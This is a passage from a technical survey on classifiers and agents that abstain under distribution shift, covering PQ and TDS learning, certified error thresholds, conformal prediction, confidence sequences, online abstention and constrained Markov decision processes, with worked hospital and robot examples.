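1. Train a classifier $h$ from $C$ on the labelled examples. Since $f$ is in $C$, a perfect fit exists, and $h$ makes no training errors.
2. Search $C$ for a rival $g$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
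3. If they disagree on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, reject every input on which they differ and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ to answer whatever remains.

The learner can do the search in step 2 with ordinary training. It builds an artificial dataset containing many copies of each training example with its usual label, plus one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite of the label $h$ gives it. The best rival is the classifier that makes the fewest errors on this dataset.

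The limit on errors follows because $f$ agrees with $h$ on all the training examples, which makes $f$ itself a possible rival. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs it still answers, $f$ would disagree with it there, and Rejectron could not have stopped.

Rejectron's bound on how much of $P$ it rejects comes from the small number of rounds. It never rejects a training example, because every rival agrees with $h$ on the training set. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and the boundary of the accepted region can't be very complicated. A simple region that contains all $n$ training examples probably contains nearly all of $P$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the accepted region misses at most about $d/(n\varepsilon)$ of $P$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $C$.

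The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because an interval can't make three points in a row positive, negative, positive.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means fewer errors on $Q$ but more rounds and more rejections on $P$. The two limits are equal when $\varepsilon = d/(n\varepsilon)$, which gives

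$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{d/n}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, this is about 1%. Ordinary learning without a shift has an error of about $d/n$, or 0.01%. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. When they are included and a 5% chance of failure is allowed, the theorem limits rejections on $P$ to about 10% and errors on $Q$ to about 20%. Lowering the rejection limit to 1% would take roughly 14 million labelled examples.

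Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes every learner has combined errors and rejections of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, however many unlabelled test inputs it sees, so only the constants in the bound might improve. An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 rare inputs, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under $P$. Ten of them are positive, and all other inputs are negative. $Q$ is uniform over the rare inputs. After 100,000 training examples, about 37% of the rare inputs have never appeared.

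If the learner rejects the unseen inputs, it rejects 0.37% of $P$. If it labels them negative, it misses about 3.7 of the ten positives and so errs on 0.37% of $Q$. Without the shift, those misses would cause errors on only 0.0037% of inputs.

The guarantee weakens further if no function in $C$ fits the labels perfectly. If the best one is wrong on up to a fraction $\eta$ of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors on $Q$ and rejections on $P$ both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. Rejectron comes close to that limit. With $\eta = 1\%$, the limit is 3.5%, and more labelled data would not lower it. Random mislabelling is easier to handle, since Rejectron still works if each label is wrong with some probability safely below one half, though it needs many more training examples.

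Rejectron's guarantee also covers an adversary who knows $h$ and chooses each test input to make it err, as long as Rejectron sees the whole batch before deciding what to reject. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified variant on handwritten letters. It trains one classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects whatever looks like test data. In one test, the adversary submitted thousands of copies of misclassified letters, each with a single pixel slightly changed. The variant made few errors on the test data and rejected few training inputs. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to reject from training data alone, got all the adversary's letters wrong. But when the new inputs were just capital letters, SelectiveNet's error rate was only 0.81% on the inputs it answered. These results suggest that seeing the test inputs mattered much more for the deliberate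 attack than for the natural shift.

### A fixed price for rejection

PQ learning sets separate limits on errors and rejections. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's approach, with a rejection cost of $c$. Their learner considers every function in $C$ that fits the training data, works out the loss on the test batch if that function were the true one, and chooses rejections to make the worst of these losses as small as possible. The calculation uses only the training data and the unlabelled test batch, so the learner doesn't need to know $P$ or $Q$. They prove that

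$$\text{expected loss} \ \le \ c \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d \log_2 3n}{n}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the last term is 0.36%. If the loss for a rejection is 0.1 and the distance is 0.4, the total is about 4.4%. When $P$ and $Q$ are identical, the first term is zero and the bound is as good as in ordinary learning, while Rejectron's guarantee is still of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound for PQ learning, because Kalai and Kanade minimize the loss on $Q$ and place no separate limit on rejections under $P$. Which approach is better depends on the application. A fixed penalty for each rejection suits a hospital that can always pay for another reading, while a limit on rejections under $P$ suits one that wants its existing patients to keep getting answers.

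Total variation distance can overstate the harm from a shift. If $P$ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and $Q$ is uniform on its lower half, the distance is 0.5, yet every input from $Q$ is familiar. A classifier's error rate can at most double, and it may be cheaper to answer everything. A refined version of the bound accounts for this. For any $b \ge 1$,

$$\text{expected loss} \ \le \ c \sum_x \max\big(Q(x) - b\,P(x),\, 0\big) + b \cdot \frac{2d \log_2 3n}{n}.$$

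The sum counts only cases that are more than $b$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$. In the three-group mix, setting $b = 5$ makes the sum zero and lowers the bound from 4.4% to 1.8%.

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, had independently reached the same trade-off earlier, in a proposal for "conservative classifiers". Taylor starts from a classifier whose average loss on $P$ is small but whose errors could be anywhere. In the worst case, they all fall on the inputs that have become most common. The system should therefore answer input $x$ with probability

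$$\min\big(1,\ b\,P(x)/Q(x)\big).$$

This limits the loss from the system's answers to $b$ times the average loss on $P$, no matter which inputs it gets wrong. The loss from rejections is $c$ times the sum in the refined bound, and the system picks $b$ to minimize the total.

Taylor's rule doesn't assume a class of functions, but it requires $P$ and an accurate prediction of $Q$. It also rejects inputs for being unfamiliar even if the unfamiliar part has no bearing on the label. In Taylor's example, the data has timestamps and every new input has a later date than anything in training, so the system would reject almost everything. Rejectron, by contrast, rejects an input only if another function in $C$ fits the training data and gives that input a different label.

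### Rejecting a whole test distribution

Rejectron relies on finding the classifier in $C$ with the fewest errors on an arbitrarily labelled dataset. For many simple classes, this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast algorithm and most computer scientists believe none exists. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for efficient algorithms by letting the learner reject the whole test distribution. In TDS learning, as they call it, the learner either rejects $Q$ or accepts it and returns a classifier for all of it. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

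- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on $Q$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Completeness:** if $Q$ is the same as $P$, it accepts.

When a TDS learner accepts the new data, it guarantees that its classifier works on that data, without seeing any of the new labels. An ordinary test for shift does not guarantee this.

One method compares moments, which are averages of products of input features, such as the average of feature 1 times feature 2. If any low-order moment of the test data differs noticeably from its value under $P$, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a low-degree polynomial to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. When the moments match, a polynomial that is close to the truth on $P$ is also close on $Q$.

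This requires the true function to lie between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap under $P$ is small. Decision trees meet this condition, as do halfspaces, which label an input by the side of a flat boundary it falls on. The known results require a well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian or random bits. Even then, some classes are harder to learn than they would be without a shift. For monotone functions of $m$ bits, ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt{m}}$, while every TDS learner needs time exponential in $m$.

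Moment matching can also reject a test set that differs from the training data by far less than the error the user is willing to accept. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) built tolerant TDS learners, which must also accept when the total variation distance is small, on the order of $\varepsilon$. These learners remove outliers instead of testing moments. If some low-degree polynomial has a much larger average square on the test data than under $P$, nearly all the inputs where it is largest must be outliers. The algorithm rejects those inputs and looks for another such polynomial.

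The same procedure rejects individual inputs, so it also produced the first efficient PQ learners for halfspaces, decision trees and several other classes when the training data are Gaussian or uniform.

| Model | What the learner can reject | Limit on harm under $Q$ | Limit on rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQ learning | Single inputs | Wrong answers on at most $\varepsilon$ of inputs | At most $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $P$ |
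| Fixed price | Single inputs | Total loss from errors and rejections | None beyond the price |
| TDS learning | All of $Q$ | Error at most $\varepsilon$ if it accepts | Must accept if $Q = P$ |
| Tolerant TDS learning | All of $Q$ | Error of about $\varepsilon$ if it accepts | Must accept if $Q$ is close to $P$ |

### Which classes a learner can handle efficiently

The efficient algorithms above depend on a convenient training distribution. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) examines how hard PQ learning is without one by comparing it with reliable learning. A reliable learner must make almost no errors of one kind, such as false positives, even when the labels are arbitrarily noisy. Kalai and Kanade proved that any class with an efficient algorithm for either problem has one for the other.

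Their PQ learner, Slice-and-Dice, first splits the inputs by the answer $h$ gives. Within each part, it trains classifiers to flag test inputs but almost no training inputs, and rejects whatever they flag. The split is necessary. Suppose the training inputs are two opposite points on a circle, the test data add another opposite pair, and every boundary in $C$ is a line through the centre. Such a line puts one point of each pair on each side, so it can't separate the old pair from the new one. After the split, each part holds one old point and one new point, which a line through the centre can separate.

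Conjunctions, rules of the form "feature 1 and feature 4 and feature 9", are among the easiest functions to learn without a shift. But the equivalence implies that an efficient PQ learner for them would also yield an efficient algorithm for learning DNFs, which join several conjunctions with "or". Finding such an algorithm was still an open problem when *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May.

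Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved that, without assumptions on the training distribution, any efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner for the same class. TDS learning is therefore no easier than PQ learning in this setting, even though a TDS learner can reject all of $Q$ at once.

If the TDS learner accepts $Q$, its classifier can answer every input. If it rejects $Q$, its decisions can help identify which inputs are new. Suppose it accepts 99% of batches of 1,000 inputs from $P$ but only 49% of batches from $Q$. Now suppose we replace the inputs in a $P$ batch one at a time with inputs from $Q$. The acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 percentage points or more. If we hold the other 999 inputs fixed at that step, the learner becomes a test of whether a single input came from $P$ or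 $Q$, but the test is only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

The PQ learner combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. It rejects inputs in regions where nearly all of them come from $Q$, which causes few rejections on $P$. It can give any answer in regions where nearly all inputs come from $P$, because errors there add little to the error under $Q$. In the remaining regions, the TDS learner accepts and supplies a classifier.

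TDS learning of conjunctions and halfspaces is therefore as hard as PQ learning of them. So a hospital can't avoid the difficulty by deciding only whether to use the model at the whole site. It needs a training distribution with helpful structure or some other source of information.

Label queries are enough to handle halfspaces in polynomial time for any $P$ and $Q$. Klivans, Patel and colleagues let the learner ask for the correct label of any point before it sees the test data. The learner asks about random points in all directions, then adds the positive ones and subtracts the negative ones. The resulting vector is almost exactly perpendicular to the boundary, so the learner can safely answer any input far enough from its estimate of the boundary. It then rescales the remaining training inputs so that a good share of them lie far from the boundary, and repeats the process until it can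 answer nearly all of $P$. In practice, the learner may ask about points that don't correspond to any real case, which a pathologist, for example, couldn't label.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption of a well-behaved training distribution and greatly widens the range of classes that PQ learners can handle under it. The "Chow" in the title refers to Chow parameters (averages of a classifier's output multiplied by products of input features), not to Chow's rule.

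Goel and colleagues' filter uses only the inputs, while the new one also uses the trained classifier's predictions. Among the inputs that the classifier labels positive, the new filter looks for a polynomial whose average is much larger on the test data than on the training data. It rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest, does the same for the inputs labeled negative, and repeats. Each step removes a much larger share of the test data than of the training data, so the filter rejects only a small share of inputs from $P$ in total.

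With this filter, the average gap between the upper and lower polynomials has to be small, rather than the average squared gap. For some classes, this exponentially reduces the polynomial degree needed. For DNFs with $s$ terms on $m$ random bits, the running time falls from about $m^{\sqrt{s}}$ to about $m^{(\log s)^2}$, close to what ordinary learning takes. The method also gives tolerant TDS learners.

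Imperfect labels still loosen the guarantee considerably. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' bound, the contribution of training error is scaled in proportion to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is now the limit on rejections under $P$. If the best function in the class is wrong on 0.5% of the training data and also fits the test data best, its training error adds 10 percentage points to the error bound when rejections are limited to 10%.

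### Limits of the guarantees

All these proofs allow any change in the inputs but almost none in the labelling rule. If two hospitals define a tumour differently, Rejectron cannot detect the difference, because every alternative classifier it considers must fit the first hospital's labels and the second hospital's images are unlabelled.

Most of these methods also need a batch of test inputs to decide what to reject, and Rejectron's theorem assumes as many test inputs as training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a content filter could answer immediately and run the rejection step once a day, so that people can review suspicious cases later. Later review is little help if the first answer has already led to surgery. They also point out that even intervals cannot be learned when inputs arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order. Other proofs deal with agents that ask for help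 or stop, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions.

The classes are simple compared with modern networks, and the bounds quickly become useless as $d$ grows. A linear classifier on 1,024 features has a VC dimension of 1,025. With 300,000 labelled patches, Rejectron's theorem allows it to reject 60% of familiar patches, and its upper bound on the error rate exceeds 100%. Actual results could be far better than these worst-case figures, but showing that would take an experiment.

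Finally, none of the guarantees for arbitrary $Q$ includes a lower bound on coverage. A learner can meet its error limit by sending nearly every patch from a new hospital to the pathologists, even if they don't have time to read them. The rejections may also fall mostly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning to classify gender from photographs of faces, a task on which commercial systems trained mostly on light-skinned people had been highly inaccurate for people with darker skin. They recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all, rather than lowering the error rate by rejecting darker-skinned faces.

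## Proofs that certify an error rate from finite samples

The guarantees for arbitrary shifts weaken as the class of possible classifiers grows, so they are of little use for modern networks. A certificate avoids this problem by treating the trained model as fixed. Developers run the model on labelled calibration cases it has never seen, count its mistakes and calculate an upper limit on its error rate. This limit holds for a model of any size, but only if the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the cases the model will later receive.

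### Certifying a threshold

Suppose a tumour detector accepts 45 calibration patches at some threshold and classifies them all correctly. If its selective risk were above 5%, the chance of this would be less than $0.95^{45}$, or 9.9%. The hospital can therefore certify a 5% risk with 90% confidence. With 44 patches the bound would be 10.5%, slightly too high for 90% confidence.

If the detector gets $k$ of its $n$ answers wrong, the hospital calculates the chance of seeing so few errors when the true risk is exactly the cap $\alpha$:

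$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

The test certifies the threshold if $p \le \delta$, where $p$ is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate equaled the cap, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a false certificate. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. For a 5% cap and 90% confidence ($\delta = 0.1$), certification requires 77 answered cases if there is one error and 105 if there are two. At the same confidence, a 1% cap requires 230 answered cases without an error. Rejected cases don't count, so a detector that answers half its inputs needs about twice as many labels.

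Developers usually want to compare several thresholds and pick the one with the highest coverage. If each of 20 unsafe thresholds has a 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one probably will. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a problem of multiple hypothesis testing. For each threshold, the hypothesis to refute is that its risk exceeds the cap. Here are four thresholds, with a 5% cap and $\delta = 10\%$:

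| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed risk | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0.046 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.037 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 4 | 2.7% | 0.126 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.062 |

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. Each $p$ must then be at most 0.025, and none of the four is. Fixed-sequence testing instead starts at the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full 10%, and stops at the first failure. It certifies 0.98 and 0.95 but stops when 0.90 fails, so it does not test 0.85, which would have passed.

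The proof uses the first threshold in the sequence whose true risk exceeds the cap. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if this one passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The order of the thresholds must not depend on the calibration data. Starting at a threshold loose enough to answer at least 45 cases also helps, because a stricter one would fail even with no errors and end the search.

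Angelopoulos and colleagues use a more general formula for $p$ that works for any loss between 0 and 1. It gives the same value as the binomial formula when there are no errors, but 0.21 instead of 0.097 when there is one error in 77 answers. The exact binomial formula therefore saves a lot of labels when every answer is either right or wrong.

Many developers skip the certificate and choose the loosest threshold whose observed risk is below the cap. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tested this practice on detectors of faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images. With 200 calibration cases, the true risk exceeded the cap in 49–73% of synthetic trials. When thresholds were certified with the exact binomial bound, the true risk never exceeded the cap as long as calibration and test cases were exchangeable.

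### Prediction sets are a different promise

Conformal prediction calibrates a model on held-out labeled cases and returns a set of labels for every input. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, each scored by how little probability the model gave to the true label. For a new input, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score. If the new case is exchangeable with the other 99, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time.

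A 95% coverage guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among answered cases. Suppose a detector answers when its prediction set contains one label and abstains when the set contains both "tumour" and "normal". A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so every miss falls on an answered case. If 100 of 1,000 patches get a single label, 50 of those answers can be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

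The guarantee also averages over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital has only one. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that with many calibration cases, about half of all samples produce a limit that misses more than 5% of true labels. Learn-then-Test's guarantee instead applies to the threshold actually chosen and holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples.

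Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from misses to other losses, provided that the loss can only fall as the sets grow. Selective risk can rise or fall as a model answers more inputs. In the earlier ten-patch example, it fell from 20% to 14% as the detector answered more patches. Learn-then-Test doesn't require the loss to move in only one direction.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, use prediction sets only on accepted cases. An acceptance threshold computed from the calibration cases alone treats them differently from the new case, so the accepted cases are no longer exchangeable. They restore exchangeability by computing the threshold from the calibration inputs and the new input together. Their method guarantees a minimum coverage and a maximum average loss among accepted cases. However, the exact version must recalculate the threshold for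 every new input, and an accepted case can still receive several labels. The proof also assumes that there is no distribution shift.

### How a shift breaks the certificate

The binomial formula assumes each answered calibration case is a draw with the same chance of error as a future answer. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, a slightly weaker assumption. Neither proof holds if the new cases come from a different distribution.

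In the earlier three-group example, answering groups A and B gave a selective risk of 4.7% before the shift. With 10,000 calibration cases, the detector would answer about 9,000 and get 420 wrong. That is enough to certify with 90% confidence that the selective risk is at most 5%. After the shift the risk is 6.8%, so the bound no longer holds. More calibration data from before the shift would only give the hospital a more precise estimate of the old risk.

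*False Sense of Safety* also tested certified thresholds on machine types and image generators that were absent from calibration. The error rate exceeded the cap in 9–30% of trials, far above the permitted $\delta$. Setting a more conservative threshold for each group restored the guarantee but severely reduced coverage.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Under covariate shift, weighting the calibration cases can correct the certificate. Each case gets the weight $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$, which measures how much more or less common such inputs have become. Weighted averages over the old data then match averages over the new data. In the three-group example, the weights are 1/3 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C. The weighted error rate among the answered cases is 6.8%, which equals the risk after the shift.

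However, a few cases can carry most of the weight. Suppose a detector answers 100 calibration patches, of which 99 have a weight of 0.8 and one, from a rare type of tissue, has a weight of 21. The weighted risk is 21% if the detector gets only the rare patch wrong, but 0.8% if it gets only one of the others wrong. By a common measure of effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, these 100 cases are equivalent to about 20 unweighted ones.

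Pournaderi analyses a similar case, in which a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the calibration data to about 1% of the test data and so has a weight of about 21. One existing method keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its weight, then applies the exact binomial bound to the cases that remain. It keeps about 5% of the cases, so it would need roughly 950 answered cases to keep 45. Two analysts with the same data can also get different results, because the selection is random.

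Pournaderi proves that weighted conformal prediction can do better by using every case. For a 5% miss rate, the amount of data it needs depends mainly on the average weight (5.2 here) in the most heavily weighted 5% of the test population, and much less on the largest weight.

This helps when large weights are confined to a small part of the new traffic. It can't do much for the pathology foundation models described earlier. Their features usually reveal the hospital, so a few of the old hospital's patches would have to represent nearly all of the new hospital's. If some new images have no counterpart in the old data, no weighting of that data can represent them.

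### Weighted e-values

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, apply weights to the error rate of answered cases. Their method, SCoRE, gives each new input an e-value $e$, a non-negative number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L \, e] \le 1,$$

where $L$ is the unknown loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A large e-value is evidence that the answer is right, because regularly giving large values to wrong answers would violate the inequality.

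If the system answers whenever $e \ge 1/\alpha$, wrong answers make up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs, because the loss from answering is never more than $\alpha L e$. To limit the error rate among answered inputs, SCoRE takes a batch of $m$ inputs and finds the largest number $\tau$ for which at least $\tau$ inputs have e-values of $m/(\alpha\tau)$ or more. It then answers those inputs.

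Suppose a threshold lets through 19 errors among 999 calibration cases. SCoRE counts the new case as a possible twentieth error, which gives an e-value of 1,000/20 = 50. In a batch of 100 inputs with a 10% cap, the model can then answer the inputs that pass the threshold if there are at least 20 of them. This is equivalent to dividing an error rate of 2% of all inputs by a coverage of 20%, which gives 10%.

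Under covariate shift, SCoRE replaces the counts of calibration cases with sums of their weights. The guarantee holds for any sample size if the weights are known, but if they are estimated, it holds only in the limit as the estimates approach the true values.

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on choosing drug candidates under an artificial shift in molecular weight, with weights estimated from data. Over 100 runs, the average cost of false leads stayed within the targets. But the shift was mild, because their formula never made one molecule more than twice as likely to be drawn as another.

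SCoRE limits the error rate averaged over calibration samples and batches, and it counts a batch with no answers as having no errors. A system that answered nothing in 90% of batches and got half its answers wrong in the rest would have an average error rate of 5%. A hospital that wants to trust each batch needs a stronger guarantee.

### Certify or refuse

A system can easily meet a risk cap by answering almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also requires the system to answer at least a fraction $\beta$ of the shifted traffic. Its procedure either certifies that the system meets both requirements or certifies nothing.

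A system's feasibility frontier is the highest coverage it can reach within its risk cap. In the three-group example with a 5% cap, the frontier fell from 90.9% to 32% after the shift. The hospital therefore can't certify a 50% coverage floor at the new site, however much data it collects. It would need a better model, a looser cap or more pathologists.

When the floor lies below the frontier, the cost of a certificate depends on the gap $s$ between them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, certification takes about

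$$n \approx \frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2} \ \text{labelled source cases} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m \approx \frac{\beta}{s^2} \ \text{unlabelled target cases},$$

where $\kappa$ is how far the risk of inputs near the frontier exceeds the cap. Unlabelled cases pay for the floor, because anyone can count how many new inputs clear a threshold. Labels pay for the risk. Two sites can have identical inputs while the supposedly safe ones are slightly riskier at one of them, just enough to make the floor unattainable, and only labels can tell these sites apart.

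After the shift, the inputs at the frontier belong to group B, whose 10% risk is 5 points above the cap, so $\kappa = 0.05$. A floor of 22% leaves a gap of 10 points. The formulas then give about 8,800 labelled cases and 22 unlabelled ones. The real numbers would be larger, but labels are likely to run out first because the formulas require about 400 times as many labelled cases as unlabelled ones. Halving the gap roughly quadruples both requirements.

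These rates are achievable when the weights are known. Liu and colleagues prove that certification can be impossible at any sample size if the developers know only that no weight exceeds some limit. Their proof divides part of the input space into many pairs of tiny cells. In each pair, one cell's risk is above the cap and the other's is below it. The proof considers two possible shifts, one that makes the riskier cells more common and one that makes the safer cells more common.

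A procedure can tell these worlds apart only if it finds labelled and unlabelled cases in the same pair. For any fixed amount of data, the pairs can be so small that this almost never happens. The coverage floor can be met with 25 percentage points to spare in one world but cannot be met in the other. A procedure that rarely issues false certificates must therefore withhold a certificate at least half the time in the feasible world too. The result holds even for weights of 1/2 and 3/2, with the cap and the floor both at 50%.

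Liu and colleagues get around this by assuming that developers can divide the inputs in advance into a limited number of groups, each with a constant weight. The procedure estimates the weights from how often each group appears in the old and new data, and adds a margin for estimation error. If the weights and the risk vary together within a group, the certificate can be false even when nothing in the data it uses indicates a problem. Liu and colleagues constructed synthetic cases in which this happened.

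They also audited the method on a grid of 1,024 synthetic settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each:

| Method | Settings where it issued certificates | Settings with significantly too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Certificate without a floor | 112 | 108 |
| Estimates used as if exact | 1,024 | 662 |

The audit counted a certificate as false if the system missed either the cap or the floor. Neither formal method issued a false certificate, but estimating the weights made certification very rare. In one setting, certifying in every run took 16,384 cases with known weights and 1,048,576 with estimated ones. The two procedures also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights accounts for at most a 64-fold increase in the cases needed.

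In a test on real data, Liu and colleagues calibrated two language models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and applied them to NewsQA, which contains questions about news articles. The requirement was to answer 60% of the questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong. The procedure did not certify that this requirement was met in any of the 2,000 trials.

These refusals alone don't show that the target was out of reach, because the same method refused in nearly all the synthetic settings, including hundreds where known weights were enough to certify. The NewsQA labels, which Liu and colleagues examined separately, provide better evidence. Within the 10% cap, the weaker model could answer an estimated 5% of questions and the stronger one 21%. For the weaker model, treating the estimates as exact led to claims of success in 99.9% of trials, despite an actual error rate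 of about 28%.

### Checking the error rate repeatedly

A certificate from one calibration sample is valid for one check. If a hospital draws a new sample every month and each check has a 10% chance of a false certificate, the chance of at least one false certificate in a year is 72%. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold at once with the stated probability, so the hospital can check after every case and stop at any time.

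One way to build such a sequence is through betting. Start with one unit of money and bet against the claim that the risk is at least 5%. Each right answer multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the risk really is 5%, the expected multiplier is

$$0.95 \times \frac{0.99}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 1,$$

and if the risk is higher, the expected multiplier is below 1. By Ville's inequality, a bet that isn't favourable on average has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. The hospital can therefore certify the 5% cap with 90% confidence as soon as the money reaches 10 units. To get a full confidence sequence, it runs such a bet against every possible error rate and keeps the rates it has not yet refuted.

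This takes 56 correct answers in a row, compared with 45 for a single check planned in advance. If one answer is wrong, it takes 96 answers in total, compared with 77 for the single check. Larger bets would bring the 56 closer to 45, but a single error would then wipe out nearly all the money.

A confidence sequence stays valid under repeated checking, but it can still be misleading after a shift. Evidence gathered before a scanner change describes the old images, and a long run of good results can hide a recent rise in errors. Restarting the test after a suspected shift solves this, but the hospital then has to collect new evidence, obtain labels for the answered cases, and account for the extra test.

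### Learning from feedback on answers alone

A chatbot may get a thumbs up or down when it answers, but it gets no feedback on an answer it withholds. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) adjusts the threshold for abstaining from this partial feedback. Its proof makes no assumption about how the questions are distributed, and holds even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing the system's earlier decisions.

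The algorithm, ExAUL, assigns a probability to each threshold in a fixed set and draws a threshold for every question. Afterwards it lowers the probability of thresholds that would have led to wrong answers or needless abstentions. One piece of feedback applies to many thresholds. If the system answers with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have produced the same answer. If it abstains at that confidence, it would also have abstained under every threshold above 0.8. As a result, ExAUL's bound has the same order as that of a method that receives the correct answer every time.

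The bound limits how far the number of errors can exceed $\alpha$ times the number of answers. As a fraction of all $T$ questions, the allowed excess shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 questions and 90% confidence, a system that answers half the questions could exceed its target risk by 14 percentage points. With three million questions, it could exceed the target by at most about 1.4 points.

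The system did much better than this in tests. Lee and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 30,000 questions that switched from trivia (TriviaQA) to questions people had typed into a search engine (Natural Questions). ExAUL controlled the selective risk at a 10% target, while errors rose sharply after the switch for a version that learned only about the threshold it had drawn. The feedback came from another language model, which agreed with human judges on about 92% of a sample of answers, so its own error rate of about 8% was close to the 10% target.

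ExAUL's guarantee covers the average over the whole stream. In mixed streams of 60,000 questions, again with a 10% target, GPT-5.4's selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when four fifths did. The risk within each dataset varied little with the mix, staying at about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA. When most questions came from TriviaQA, the system met its target overall, but its answers to Natural Questions were wrong about three times as often as its answers to TriviaQA.

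## Proofs about agents that act and can make irreversible mistakes

When a system acts, its errors can change the situations it faces next or stop it from operating, and declining to act has consequences too. A tumour detector that mislabels one patch still receives the same next patch, but a delivery robot that takes a wrong turn ends up somewhere else, and one that drives down a staircase may never operate again.

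### Maximizing reward under a safety limit

The standard model of such a system is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$, an agent observes a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost $c(s_t, a_t)$ and a limit $d$ on its expected total:

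$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

For the robot, the reward might be parcels delivered and the cost might be collisions. Abstention is one more action, such as standing still or calling an operator. If the robot knew all the probabilities, rewards and costs, finding the best policy for a small building would be a routine calculation. The problem is difficult mostly because the robot has to learn them while it operates.

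Ordinary learning algorithms try every action and make up for bad results later. A safety limit has to hold during these trials too, but the agent may only be able to recognize a harmful action by trying it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, so without further assumptions the agent can only guess.

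Feedback is also scarcer than in classification. The label on a tissue patch shows which answer was right, but an agent sees only the result of the action it took. A robot that passes a pallet on the left learns nothing about the right side, and it learns about neither side if it stands still.

The agent's behavior also affects the data it collects. A cautious robot rarely enters narrow corridors, so its records contain little evidence about a bolder policy that uses such corridors all day. Switching policies causes a distribution shift even if the building stays the same.

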